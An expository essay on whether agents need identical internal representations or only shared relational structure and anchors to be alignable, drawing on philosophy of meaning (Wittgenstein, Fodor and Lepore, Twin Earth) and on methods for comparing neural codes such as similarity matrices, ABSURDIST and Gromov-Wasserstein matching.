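# Must agents share internal representations to stay alignable, or only the relations between situations?

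## What does it mean for two agents to share a concept?

A concept, as philosophers and psychologists use the word, lets an agent sort things into kinds, draw conclusions about them and decide how to treat them. Roughly, two people share the concept of red when each can rely on the other to apply it the same way. For example, they call the same tomatoes red, judge red to be closer to orange than to green, and stop at the same traffic light. It is much less clear what must happen inside them to make this possible. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have debated this, mostly in separate literatures, and their proposals range from identical inner states to only a similar pattern of relations.

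An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot or a language model. A situation is a circumstance the agent meets, such as seeing a ripe tomato or stopping at a red light. When an agent sees the tomato, its internal state changes. In a brain, neurons fire at certain rates. In an artificial neural network, each unit (a rough counterpart of a neuron) takes on a number called its activation, and these numbers together form a list, or vector. An internal state is a representation if it stands for something and guides what the agent does. Relational structure is the pattern of relations among the agent's concepts, regardless of how the agent encodes each one. For example, red resembles orange, everything scarlet is red, and nothing is red and green all over.

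Two agents are alignable if their concepts match well enough for each to predict and correct the other's use of words in the situations that matter. This is a weaker condition than agreement. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) give the example of John, who believes that mushrooms grow from seeds, and Joan, who believes that they grow from spores. An observer must match John's "mushroom" with Joan's before judging his concept to be less informed. Without that match, there is no error to correct, because the two may be talking about different things.

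### Three colours in two codes

Suppose Agent A has only two units, so it represents each colour as a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane. Agent B represents each colour with the same point rotated by a quarter turn.

| Colour | A's code | B's code | Cosine similarity of the two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Orange | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Green | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

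Cosine similarity is the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. It is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, divided by the lengths of the two vectors. All the codes here have length 1, so the similarity between A's and B's codes for orange is 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. By this measure A and B have nothing in common, and anyone who used A's codes to read B's activity would do badly, because B's red is nearest to A's orange, B's orange is nearest to A's green, and B's green is equally far from A's red and A's green.

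Within A, the distance from red to orange is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63; from orange to green it is 1.90, and from red to green 2.00. The three distances within B are the same, since turning a sheet of paper does not change the distances between points on it. A similarity matrix is a table of how similar or distant each pair of items is within one agent, and A and B have the same one.

A's code for red does not resemble B's code for red, so the two codes lack first-order similarity. But the relations among A's codes resemble the relations among B's, which is second-order similarity. The distinction goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who drew it in 1970 for an object and the mind's representation of it, rather than for two agents. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that the mental representation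 of a square need not be square, but should lie closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. Shepard and Chipman called such a correspondence between relations a second-order isomorphism.

Real systems can also show clear second-order similarity with almost no first-order similarity. Cowley and colleagues took Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and extracted a vector for each of 18 words and phrases about water, from "ice" to "boiling water", and for temperatures in degrees. Within each domain, they computed the steps from one item to another, such as from icy to boiling water and from 1 °C to 100 °C. Corresponding steps pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07. Yet steps that resembled each other among the water words tended to do so among the temperatures as well, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between the two tables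 of similarities. Shuffled pairings gave an average correlation of 0.31, which is above zero because two steps with a common endpoint resemble each other under any pairing. Both domains are in one model, so the result has no direct bearing on two agents.

### Why the codes differ when the behaviour does not

Differences like a quarter turn are close to normal in neural networks, because the order of the units is arbitrary. In a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output), each hidden unit uses its incoming weights to take a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed function to that sum. It then sends the result through its outgoing weights to the output, which adds up what it receives. If two hidden units are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the output adds the same terms in a different order. The network therefore behaves exactly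 as before on every possible input, but two entries in its vector of hidden activations are exchanged.

The network computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ is the incoming weights, W₂ is the outgoing weights and σ is the fixed function. Because σ acts on each hidden unit in the same way, reordering the units with a matrix P and undoing the reordering with P⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged: W₂P⁻¹σ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x). *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) recounts that Hecht-Nielsen observed this in 1990. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same behaviour.

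*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys further changes of this kind. If σ is the S-shaped function tanh, flipping the sign of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two minus signs cancel. One swap and one sign flip take (x, y) to (−y, x), which is the quarter turn between A and B. The two agents could therefore be the same network with its hidden layer rearranged, though their codes would be slightly smaller because tanh never quite reaches 1. If sharing a concept required identical codes, they would share no concept of red, even though they name every colour alike.

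The survey also shows a problem with simply comparing distances instead of codes. In a linear network (one without σ), any invertible matrix can transform the hidden codes as long as the outgoing weights undo the transformation, and some of these transformations stretch the distances between codes. For example, if we multiply A's second coordinate by 3 and divide the matching outgoing weights by 3, the outputs stay the same, but orange moves to (0.8, 1.8). Orange is now 2.55 from green, while red is still 2.00 from green, although red and green were the most distant pair before the change. Equal distances are good evidence of a common structure, but unequal distances between raw activations are weaker evidence against one, because distances in some networks depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

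The cases so far involve versions of a single network. Networks trained separately differ in less regular ways. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two image classifiers of different design and comparable accuracy, one of which encodes "fluffy Persian cat" in 512 numbers and the other in 2,048. Cosine similarity is undefined for lists of different lengths, so the two codes are neither similar nor dissimilar in the first-order sense. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a computer model with a brain, because they must first define which unit of the model corresponds to which recording channel, as *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) explains. Similarity matrices avoid this problem because their size depends only on the number of inputs. Thirty pictures give a 30-by-30 table whether the system has five hundred units or a billion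 neurons.

### Relations among concepts and links to situations

A concept is related both to other concepts and to the things it is a concept of. The concept of a dog is related to the concepts of a cat, of loyalty and of being domesticated, and also to actual dogs. Goldstone and Rogosky call a concept's connections to other concepts the conceptual web and its connection to the world external grounding. They count as grounding anything from outside the web that bears on a concept, whether perception, a label or a teacher's signal. An anchor is a known link between a concept in one agent and something outside that agent's web, either a situation in the world or the corresponding concept in another agent. For example, pointing at a tomato and saying "red" supplies an anchor.

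Anchors are very useful for comparing neural networks. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors that come from different bodies of text, on about 20,000 English words that occur in both. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. They then drew 300 words at random as anchors and redescribed each word by its cosine similarities to those anchors, computed within its own collection. The average cosine between a word's two descriptions was 0.86 and, more tellingly, the closest match to a word in the other collection was usually the word itself. This works for the same reason as in the example of the three colours. Once A and B know that their codes for red correspond, each can describe orange as "cosine 0.8 with red", because the quarter turn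 between their codes doesn't change that cosine.

A finding of shared structure can depend heavily on what the networks were given in common. In one of the earliest such findings, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different numerical codes, which Laakso and Cottrell likened to the sensory systems of different species. They then computed the distances between hidden states within each network and correlated these distances across networks. For three of the input codes, the correlations were all above 0.8. Those three codes were already fairly alike, two of them almost perfectly correlated, so some of the agreement may have come from the inputs, though in a second experiment the hidden states mirrored their inputs only weakly. A fourth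 code, which numbered the samples in sequence, produced hidden states that agreed less well with the rest, and in the second experiment the correlation fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think reduced training is the most likely cause. Even so, the low correlation indicates that learning the same five colour words does not by itself make two networks arrange the colours alike.

Laakso and Cottrell also had to know which colour sample produced each hidden state before they could line up the two networks' tables of distances. Those labels served as anchors, as did the 300 shared words in Moschella and colleagues' study and Cowley and colleagues' decision to pair icy water with 1 °C. None of these studies found the match from relations alone, and whether an algorithm can do so is a separate problem.

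### What the agents might need in common

The most demanding view is that the two agents need identical representations. Having the same inner states, connected to the world in the same way, would readily explain mutual understanding, but it may not be necessary. In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed a version of this requirement against the theory that a concept's meaning is its position in a space of neural activity. In a passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote, they argued that two such spaces can be the same only given "the identity of their dimensions", and that deciding when two dimensions are the same raises the original problem of deciding when two meanings are the same. Reordering a network's hidden units does not refute this argument, because it concerns dimensions of meaning rather than single neurons, and a moved unit still responds to whatever it responded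 to before. Reordering does rule out the cruder requirement that both agents have the same activity in the same units.

Laakso and Cottrell replied that, on the theory under attack, points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they conform to the same set of distance relations, whatever the axes mean and however many there are. On this view, relational structure is enough for two agents to share a concept. Goldstone and Rogosky gave the view some support with a program that pairs the concepts of two systems using only the similarities among concepts within each system. But they concluded that relations among concepts and external grounding strengthen one another, which leads to a third position, that agents need both relational structure and anchors.

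A calculation in Mastrogiovanni's *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) shows what the anchors might be for. Two agents must time the hand-off of a moving object. One estimates the object's distance and speed, the other estimates directly how long it will take to arrive, and both can convert their estimate into a clock time. Suppose they can use only the difference between the two clock times. If both expect the object at 12 seconds and it arrives at 10, the difference is zero, but both are two seconds late. This shared error does no harm if they only need to move in step with each other, so they need no anchor. If the task depends on when the object actually arrives, they need exactly one independent measurement, which a landmark or a moment of contact might provide. The example is theoretical, not experimental, and the relation it describes is between two agents'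 estimates of one quantity, not among the many concepts of a single agent. Still, it shows that how much two agents must share depends on their task.

Of the purposes for which two agents might share a concept, talking and cooperating require the least. A and B from the colour example can do both with entirely different codes, provided that they apply their words to the same tomatoes and traffic lights. Acting on another's values requires more. An assistant who acts on someone's wish to avoid harm must apply "harm" as she would, including in cases she has never considered, and must also be motivated by her wish. Understanding the concept doesn't guarantee that motivation, since a burglar may understand "private property" exactly as the householder does and still steal. Value alignment, which means that an AI system acts on the goals and values people want it to act on, therefore requires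 more than being alignable, although a system could hardly achieve it if its concepts didn't match theirs.

Whether two agents have the same experience is a further question. Laakso and Cottrell concede that we may be unable to compare experiences, and claim only to compare neural representations. A and B have the same similarity matrix and could correct each other's colour words indefinitely, but no entry in the matrix settles whether red looks the same to both. Someone who thinks experience depends on the particular inner states will suspect that red looks different to A and B, while someone who thinks it depends on the relations between those states will conclude that it must look the same.

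## Why might meaning depend on relations rather than inner states?

Agents A and B name every colour alike, although their inner codes are a quarter turn apart. Many philosophers would add that A and B mean the same thing by "red". They could argue that people teach and correct words in public situations, such as in front of a tomato, so any inner code that keeps the links between those situations and the words will support the same use of the words. Two agents can therefore mean the same thing by a word without having the same code. This conclusion also assumes that meaning depends on how agents use a word and not on what goes on inside them when they use it, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that assumption.

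### From public teaching to inner codes

A parent who teaches a child "red" points at things they can both see. If the child calls a lemon red, the parent can correct the word while knowing nothing about the child's neurons. Even words for sensations are partly taught this way, since adults supply the word "pain" when a child has fallen over and is crying. This account fits words such as "electron" less well, because people learn them mostly from other words, though other speakers still correct misuse in the open. Corrections also cover only a finite number of cases, so two children who have received the same corrections on tomatoes and lemons may still disagree about terracotta.

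The premise about codes is close to a mathematical truth. Let e be the process that turns a situation s into an inner state, and let d be the process that turns that state into a word, so the agent says d(e(s)). A second agent has the states g(e(s)), where g is any recoding that gives different states different codes. If the second agent undoes g before applying d, it says d(g⁻¹(g(e(s)))), which equals d(e(s)) in every situation. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights is a special case. The recoding must not merge states that produce different words, and the process that turns states into words has to change to match the new code.

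When we say two people use a word the same way, we always mean over some range of situations. A driver who can't tell red from green can still stop at traffic lights by checking whether the top or bottom lamp is lit. On the road he applies "red" to the same signals as everyone else, but he may fail to find a ripe tomato among the leaves.

### The beetle in the box

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known illustration of the further assumption, that meaning goes with use, in section 293 of his *Philosophical Investigations*. He supposes that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". In the translation that the New Statesman (2024) quotes, "No one can look in anybody else's box", and everyone claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might contain different things, or a thing that keeps changing, or nothing at all. If "beetle" still has a use,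 that use can't be to name the thing in the box, since people would use the word in the same way whatever was there. Wittgenstein remarks that one can "divide through" by the thing in the box and it cancels out, as the recoding g does.

Wittgenstein argued against the idea that "pain" gets its meaning from a private object that each person knows only from his own case. One can reject that idea and still accept that people have pains. Merrill and Jaakko Hintikka even argue that Wittgenstein accepted private experiences, though *Philosophical Investigations 293* reports that another scholar called their reading "daredevil".

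A neuroscientist can examine a neural code, whereas no one can look at the beetle in another person's box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that Wittgenstein distinguished a private language, which only its speaker could understand, from a personal code, which others could in principle decipher. The inner states of A and B are like the personal code. The argument about codes therefore needs only the fact that speakers teach and correct one another without consulting the codes, and doesn't depend on the contested claims about private sensation. Codes can still affect what speakers do, and perhaps what they say, so a difference between codes is irrelevant to meaning only if it doesn't affect how speakers use words.

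### What functionalism adds

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states, whatever it is made of. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, mention the usual comparison with artefacts: vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, and pawns can be wooden or plastic. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. If mental states are like amplifiers and pawns, it is not surprising that different codes can play the same role.

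Functionalism also implies that having the same code isn't enough. Fodor and Lepore imagine a set of neurons in which a certain pattern of activity has the function of making the animal flee. Suppose we build the same neurons, with the same connections among them, into a larger brain. The pattern may no longer make the animal flee, and may have no function at all, because its function depends on what else the neurons connect to. So sharing a code is neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to share a function.

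Fodor accepted all this but denied that function settles meaning. He thought that a belief differs from a desire in its function, but that a belief is about dogs because of a causal relation between dogs and the concept of a dog. Functionalism therefore gives good support to the premise about codes but weaker support to the assumption about meaning.

### Roles inside the head and roles that reach out

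The assumption about meaning comes from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its conceptual role, the part it plays in an agent's perception, inference and action. In its modern form, the theory goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who described moves into language, within it and out of it. For example, a person sees a tomato and says "that's red" (into), infers that it is ripe (within), and picks it (out). Robert Brandom has developed the inferential part in most detail. On his account, someone who calls a tomato red all over is committed to its being coloured and loses the right to call it green, and other speakers keep track of such commitments.

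The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure went further and held that a concept has no content apart from its differences from neighbouring concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky discuss his example of "mutton", which doesn't cover live sheep because English has the word "sheep" for them. If "mutton" disappeared, neighbouring words would take on its meaning.

A role made up only of relations to other concepts does not seem to determine what a concept refers to. Goldstone and Rogosky quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could find out which words appear in the definitions of which others, but could never use this to pick out a dog. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must be connected to something other than symbols.

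Conceptual role theorists have two ways to connect concepts to the world. Gilbert Harman widened the role to include a concept's relations to outside objects as well as to other concepts. Ned Block kept the role inside the head, including the effects of perception and the causes of movement, and added reference to the world as a second factor in meaning. Either account supports the argument about codes, whose second premise concerns links to situations. That argument needs more than relations among concepts, because a code can preserve all of them while losing its links to tomatoes and traffic lights.

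### If every belief counts, does anyone share a concept?

Fodor and Lepore's main objection to conceptual role semantics is that it makes meaning holistic, so that the meaning of each concept depends on all the others. They give the example of two people whose concepts of Nebraska are alike, except that one believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. If the meaning of "Nebraska" is its whole role, this difference gives them different concepts. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so no two people would ever share a concept. They couldn't even disagree about Nebraska, since they would be talking about different things. Goldstone and Rogosky point out that the same reasoning applies to one person at two times. Somebody who looked up the distance to Guadalajara would have exchanged one concept of Nebraska for another, rather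 than learnt something about Nebraska.

An obvious reply is that only some of the connections make up the meaning. Being unmarried would be part of the meaning of "bachelor", while being untidy would just be something people believe about bachelors. This requires a line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which philosophers call the analytic/synthetic distinction. W. V. Quine argued that nobody can draw this line in a principled way, and Fodor and Lepore agree.

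Another way out is to require only that meanings be similar, not the same. On this view, two people have similar concepts of George Washington if they share enough of their beliefs about him. Goldstone and Rogosky describe a dilemma that Fodor raised against this view in 1998. If the shared beliefs are literally the same, the account still depends on sameness of content. If they are only similar, the account is circular, because it uses similarity of content between beliefs to explain similarity of content between concepts.

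The dilemma is serious for a theorist who has only beliefs to compare, but the comparison can rest on something other than beliefs. Two people can call the same tomato red, or pick out the same man in a portrait, and an observer can check this without first deciding what they mean. Similarities within each system may also help with the comparison, which is why Goldstone and Rogosky, in *The Role of Roles in Translating Across Conceptual Systems*, offer their matching program as an answer to Fodor.

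Fodor and Lepore also object that a theory of similar meanings couldn't do what a theory of meaning should do, such as specify when a sentence is true. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. A theory of meaning should also help to explain what people do. A woman who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with an imitation, however similar. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without, because the tiger's stripes camouflage it, but much of the purpose of cognition is to tell the two apart. Their general point is that things are similar only in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one.

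This is a good argument against relying on overall similarity. Two agents whose concepts of poison agree in 99 respects out of 100 may differ in the one that determines whether they serve the mushrooms. But it is a weaker argument against the claim that agents with similar roles can understand each other. Two people can have somewhat different beliefs about death and still apply "dead" to exactly the same people. A and B are alignable only if they apply their concepts the same way in the situations that matter, and which respects count depends on those situations.

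Scientists who compare brains with neural networks also have to choose which kind of similarity to measure. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as overrun with competing measures of similarity between neural codes and calls for researchers to converge on a set of core principles. A high score on one of these measures means that two systems are alike in the respect it measures, but a task may depend on a different one.

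### Churchland's reply, and a test with colours

In their second objection, Fodor and Lepore demand to know when two agents' spaces have the same dimensions. They were objecting to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who treated concepts as positions in such a space. In one of his examples, the axes are facial features such as the width of the nose, each face occupies a region, and faces that look alike lie close together.

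Fodor and Lepore use rocks to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose one agent has only three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. A second agent has the same three and puts rocks at the same place on them, but it also has an axis for animacy, on which rocks score higher than turtles. Fodor and Lepore think the two agents' concepts of a rock are not similar, even though the smaller space fits inside the larger one, because an extra axis can change the concept altogether.

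In 1998 Churchland changed his position and no longer held that a point's content depends on the axes of the space. In the new version, which Shea (2003) quotes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

Churchland cited as evidence the colour-sorting networks of Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, which he called "a decisive answer" to Fodor and Lepore. Laakso and Cottrell encoded light measurements from 627 colour samples in four ways. One code used 12 decimal numbers per sample, and another used 96 binary digits. In the first experiment they trained five networks on each code, all with three hidden units but different random starting weights. In the second they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten.

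| Networks compared | Hidden units | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Same input code, different starting weights | 3 | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and Gaussian codes | 3 | above 0.8 |
| Decimal code, different numbers of hidden units | 3 to 10 | 0.93 on average |
| Sequential code, different numbers of hidden units | 3 to 10 | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal code with sequential code | 3 to 10 | about 0.3 |

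The Gaussian code represented each measurement as a bump of activity across five units, and the sequential code numbered the samples in order. Networks with only one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Copying the input can't explain why networks of different sizes agreed, because the distances between their internal representations correlated with the distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the decimal code and 0.33 for the sequential code.

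Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version in 2000. According to Shea, its measure compares the order of the distances instead of their size. The score is +1 if the pairs of samples, ordered from closest to most distant, come in the same order in both networks, and −1 for a perfect mismatch. Shea reports that every pair of networks with at least three hidden units scored high.

These figures may be weaker evidence about the arrangement of the colours than they appear. Suppose that two networks divide the samples equally among five colours and give all samples of one colour the same hidden state. A fifth of all pairs then have a distance of zero in both networks. Suppose also that the distances between different colours average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and are unrelated across the two networks. The expected correlation is still about 0.83, because both networks group the same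 samples together. A correlation just above 0.8 could therefore mean only that the networks sort the samples alike, which Laakso and Cottrell trained them to do. The correlation of 0.93 is harder to explain this way, but it is possible if the distances between colours vary less.

Fodor and Lepore rejected Churchland's reply for another reason, accusing him of confusing neural spaces with semantic ones. An axis in a neural space stands for the activity of one neuron, while an axis in a semantic space stands for a property, such as hardness, that an agent takes things to have. Laakso and Cottrell might show how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

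They are right about the experiment. All the networks learned the same five labels for the same samples, and none had a belief comparable to the one about Guadalajara, so the result bears on differences in code but not in belief. That is enough to support the argument from public teaching, whose only claim is that codes may differ, but it falls well short of showing that relational structure fixes meaning. Even on codes, the evidence is mixed. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues from 2000 in which networks trained on the same task developed quite different arrangements of hidden states.

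Another critic, Calvo Garzón, objected that two networks might represent the same things but arrange them differently, and Laakso and Cottrell's test would then wrongly count them as different. Shea agrees that the test is too strict. In his own theory, distances only sort hidden states into clusters, so that nearby states count as the same representation. What a cluster represents depends on how it connects to samples and outputs, not on its distance from other clusters. So two networks could share the concept of red even if the red cluster lay next to orange in one and next to blue in the other. They would agree about which samples are red but might well disagree about which colours resemble red. Whether that counts as sharing the concept depends on whether judging resemblance is one of the uses that matter.

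### Twin Earth

The holism objection was that roles differ too easily for anyone to share a meaning. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth raises the opposite problem, since he describes a case in which the roles match perfectly but the meanings differ. As Goldstone and Rogosky retell it, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that what people there call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks, feels and behaves like water. A person on Earth and her molecule-for-molecule duplicate on Twin Earth both think "water is wet". Their inner states are the same, and so is every relation among their concepts, but Putnam argues that one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. He concludes that what happens in the head is not enough to fix what a word means.

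Theories of meaning deal with the case differently.

| Theory | What fixes the meaning of "water" | Do the two people mean the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Role inside the head | Relations among concepts, sensory input and movement | Yes |
| Wide role (Harman) | The same relations, plus relations to outside objects | No |
| Two factors (Block) | Role inside the head, plus reference | Same role, different reference |
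| Causal theory (Fodor) | A causal relation to a kind of thing | No |

The duplicates in the Twin Earth thought experiment share identical codes as well as inner roles, so the case counts equally against the idea that either one fixes meaning. It does not refute the premise about codes, but it does show that the links to situations must include links to the things themselves, not only to how they look and feel.

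The duplicates would nevertheless get along well. If the one from Earth visited Twin Earth, she could ask for a glass of water, warn people about a flood and correct a child who called milk "water". The difference would show only in situations where the composition matters, such as in a laboratory or when a doctor gave her a medicine that dissolves in H₂O but not in XYZ. The two are alignable for household purposes but not for chemistry, and they could not have discovered this by comparing their concepts.

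The two-factor theory also answers the holism objection better than similarity alone can. Both people in Fodor and Lepore's example refer to the same state when they say "Nebraska", whatever each believes about its distance from Guadalajara. This shared reference lets them disagree about the state and correct each other. The roles the word plays in their thinking then need only be similar enough for each to follow the other. Quine and the later Putnam doubted that links to the world fix reference as firmly as this reply requires.

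Fodor and Lepore ask why anyone who accepts the second factor should keep the first. If a causal relation to red things gives the concept of red its content, a causal relation to dogs should do the same for the concept of a dog, and roles become unnecessary. The usual reply is that reference alone does not explain what people do. Someone may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did. The two names refer to the same man, but she will go to a lecture on Twain and skip one on Clemens. To predict that, or to see which of her beliefs needs correcting, we have to know the role each name plays in her thinking.

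A two-factor theorist must explain what keeps a concept's reference and role matched, for example why a concept that refers to water doesn't have the role of a number. For people, public teaching is a plausible explanation. If a child says "water" when she sees water but then tries to divide it by three as if it were a number, the same adults who taught her to apply the word will correct her.

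## Can concepts be matched from internal relations alone?

A parent who corrects a child's use of "water" supplies an anchor, because both can see the glass. An observer with no anchors would have only two similarity matrices, one for each agent, with no labels on the rows. She would have to match the rows of one to the rows of the other so that the matrices agree as closely as possible. Three concepts allow 6 pairings, ten allow about 3.6 million, and fifteen allow about 1.3 trillion, so she would soon be unable to check them all. Algorithms can still find the right pairing, sometimes without a mistake. They do best when the agents have many concepts, the two matrices differ little, and both agents have learned about much the same things.

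### ABSURDIST

Goldstone and Rogosky's matching program, ABSURDIST (Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation), is a small network that evaluates all candidate pairs at once. It has one unit for each pairing of a concept in agent A with a concept in agent B, so two agents with 15 concepts each need 225 units. A unit's activation ranges from 0 (the two concepts don't correspond) to 1 (they do). All activations start near 0.5, with random variation (standard deviation 0.05), and the program then updates them thousands of times.

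On each update, units that fit with a given unit raise its activity, and units that compete with it lower it. For example, the green–green unit supports the unit that pairs A's red with B's red if red and green are equally far apart in A and in B, and it gives more support the more active it is. The red–red unit competes with every unit that pairs either red with something else, because a concept should have at most one counterpart.

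Let C(q,x) be the activation of the unit that pairs A's concept q with B's concept x. Let D be the distances within A, D′ the distances within B, and m and n the numbers of concepts. The support for the pair is

R(q,x) = Σ e^(−|D(q,r) − D′(x,y)|) · C(r,y) / (min(m,n) − 1),

where the sum runs over all of A's other concepts r and all of B's other concepts y. The exponential is 1 when two distances agree and approaches 0 as they diverge. The competition, I(q,x), is the average activation of the rival units. The unit's net input is

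N(q,x) = αE(q,x) + βR(q,x) − χI(q,x),

where E is any outside evidence that q and x correspond, and the three weights add up to 1. To match from relations alone, Goldstone and Rogosky set α to 0, β to 0.4 and χ to 0.6. A positive net input moves the activation towards 1 and a negative one moves it towards 0:

C ← C + N(1 − C) if N ≥ 0, and C ← C + N·C if N < 0.

After a fixed number of updates, usually 4,000, the program accepts every pair whose activation is above 0.55.

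In the earlier three-colour example, if every unit starts at exactly 0.5, green–green has a support of 0.95, orange–orange 0.64, red–red 0.63, and each of the six wrong pairs 0.61. Green–green has the most support because green is almost equally far from red and orange, so even the mismatched comparisons add to its support. All units face the same competition, so the first update raises green–green to 0.540 and lowers red–red to 0.475 and the wrong pairs to 0.472. On the next update, the support for red–green drops to 0.58 because it gets no support from green–green, which is now the strongest unit. Red–orange does get support from green–green and stays at 0.61, close to red–red's 0.63, so red and orange are hard to tell apart. In a real run, the random differences at the start are more than ten times as large as red–red's lead over red–orange after one update, so with so few concepts they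 can decide the result.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on artificial concepts. They scattered points at random over a square, copied them to make a second system, and shifted each copy slightly. When the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.3%, the program recovered every pair in fewer than half of the trials with three concepts, in 74% with five and in 92% with fifteen. A larger system has more possible wrong matches, but each concept also has more distances that help identify it. At this noise level, the program usually either found every pair or accepted none, so an observer could often tell when it had failed.

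With 0.6% noise, the program recovered all fifteen pairs in only 17% of trials. That is far above chance (less than one in a trillion), but a steep fall for so little noise. If the percentage refers to the width of the square, the typical shift was only 6 units. The program is this sensitive because the exponential compares distances in raw units. Two equal distances give 1, while distances of 300 and 306 give e^(−6), or about 0.0025. Measuring in larger units would make the program more tolerant of noise but worse at telling similar distances apart.

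Two concepts can have the same list of distances to other concepts and still be distinguishable. In one example with five concepts, two of them each lay 187, 278, 333 and 400 units from the other four, though in a different order. The program always paired them correctly, because the neighbours' own relations can be used to tell which neighbour lies at which distance. This would fail only if there were an exact symmetry, meaning that concepts could be exchanged without changing any relation.

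A little outside information helped disproportionately. In systems of fifteen concepts with 0.6% noise, the program got 31% of the pairs right from relations alone. Goldstone and Rogosky then set the starting value of one correct pair's unit to 1 instead of 0.5. If this had fixed only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most 35.6%, since (0.31 × 14 + 1)/15 = 0.356. The actual gain was much larger, because the known pair supported pairs consistent with it, which in turn supported others. This benefit beyond the known pair generally grew with the number of concepts. A starting value of 0.75 also helped.

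Another test used closeness in absolute position as the outside evidence, as if both agents could measure the size and brightness of what they were thinking about. Relations alone did better than positions alone, but Goldstone and Rogosky got the best results by splitting the same total weight equally between the two. A small shift can make one concept's distances to other concepts look like another's without moving it far, so each kind of evidence can make up for errors in the other.

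### The Gromov-Wasserstein objective

Instead of building a matching from local support, we can give every complete matching a score and look for the lowest. The usual score comes from the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which the mathematician Facundo Mémoli developed for comparing shapes and other sets of points that have no common coordinates. It chooses the matching G that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² G_ik G_jl,

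where the sum runs over all concepts i and j of one agent and all concepts k and l of the other. G_ik is 1 if the matching pairs i with k, and 0 if it doesn't. The product G_ik G_jl is therefore 1 only when i goes with k and j goes with l. The sum adds up the squared differences between each distance in one agent and the distance between the counterparts in the other.

With three colours, we can score all six matchings by hand, counting each pair of colours once.

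| B's counterparts of A's red, orange and green | Score |
|---|---|
| Red, orange, green (correct) | 0 |
| Orange, red, green | 0.02 |
| Green, orange, red | 3.20 |
| Orange, green, red | 3.48 |
| Green, red, orange | 3.48 |
| Red, green, orange | 3.74 |

Swapping red and green gives a mismatch of 3.20, because it pairs the short distance from red to orange with the long one from orange to green, and vice versa. Swapping red and orange gives a mismatch of only 0.02, because red and orange are almost equally far from green (2.00 and 1.90) and the distance between them is the same in either order.

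A little noise is enough to reverse this near-tie. Suppose B's orange moves by 0.1 in each coordinate, from (−0.6, 0.8) to (−0.7, 0.9). B's orange is now 2.02 from B's green, while B's red is still 2.00 from green. The correct matching scores 0.022 and the swap scores 0.017, so the method picks the wrong one. In general, the swap's score is higher than the correct matching's by 2 × (a × b), where a is how much farther red is from green than orange is in A, and b is the same difference in B. Once b becomes negative, the swap has the lower score. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the wrong matching has the lowest score. Green is still safely matched.

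With more concepts, the lowest score becomes hard to find, because choosing the best one-to-one matching is a quadratic assignment problem, which has no known efficient general method. Mémoli's formulation relaxes the problem by letting G divide a concept among several counterparts, for example 0.7 to one and 0.3 to another, as long as each concept's shares add up to a fixed total. The usual solver starts from a guess and uses the current G to calculate a penalty for each pair. The penalty for pairing i with k is Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² G_jl, summed over j and l. The solver then finds the matching with the lowest total penalty, recalculates the penalties and repeats. A penalty is high roughly where ABSURDIST's support would be low, so the two methods use the relations in much the same way.

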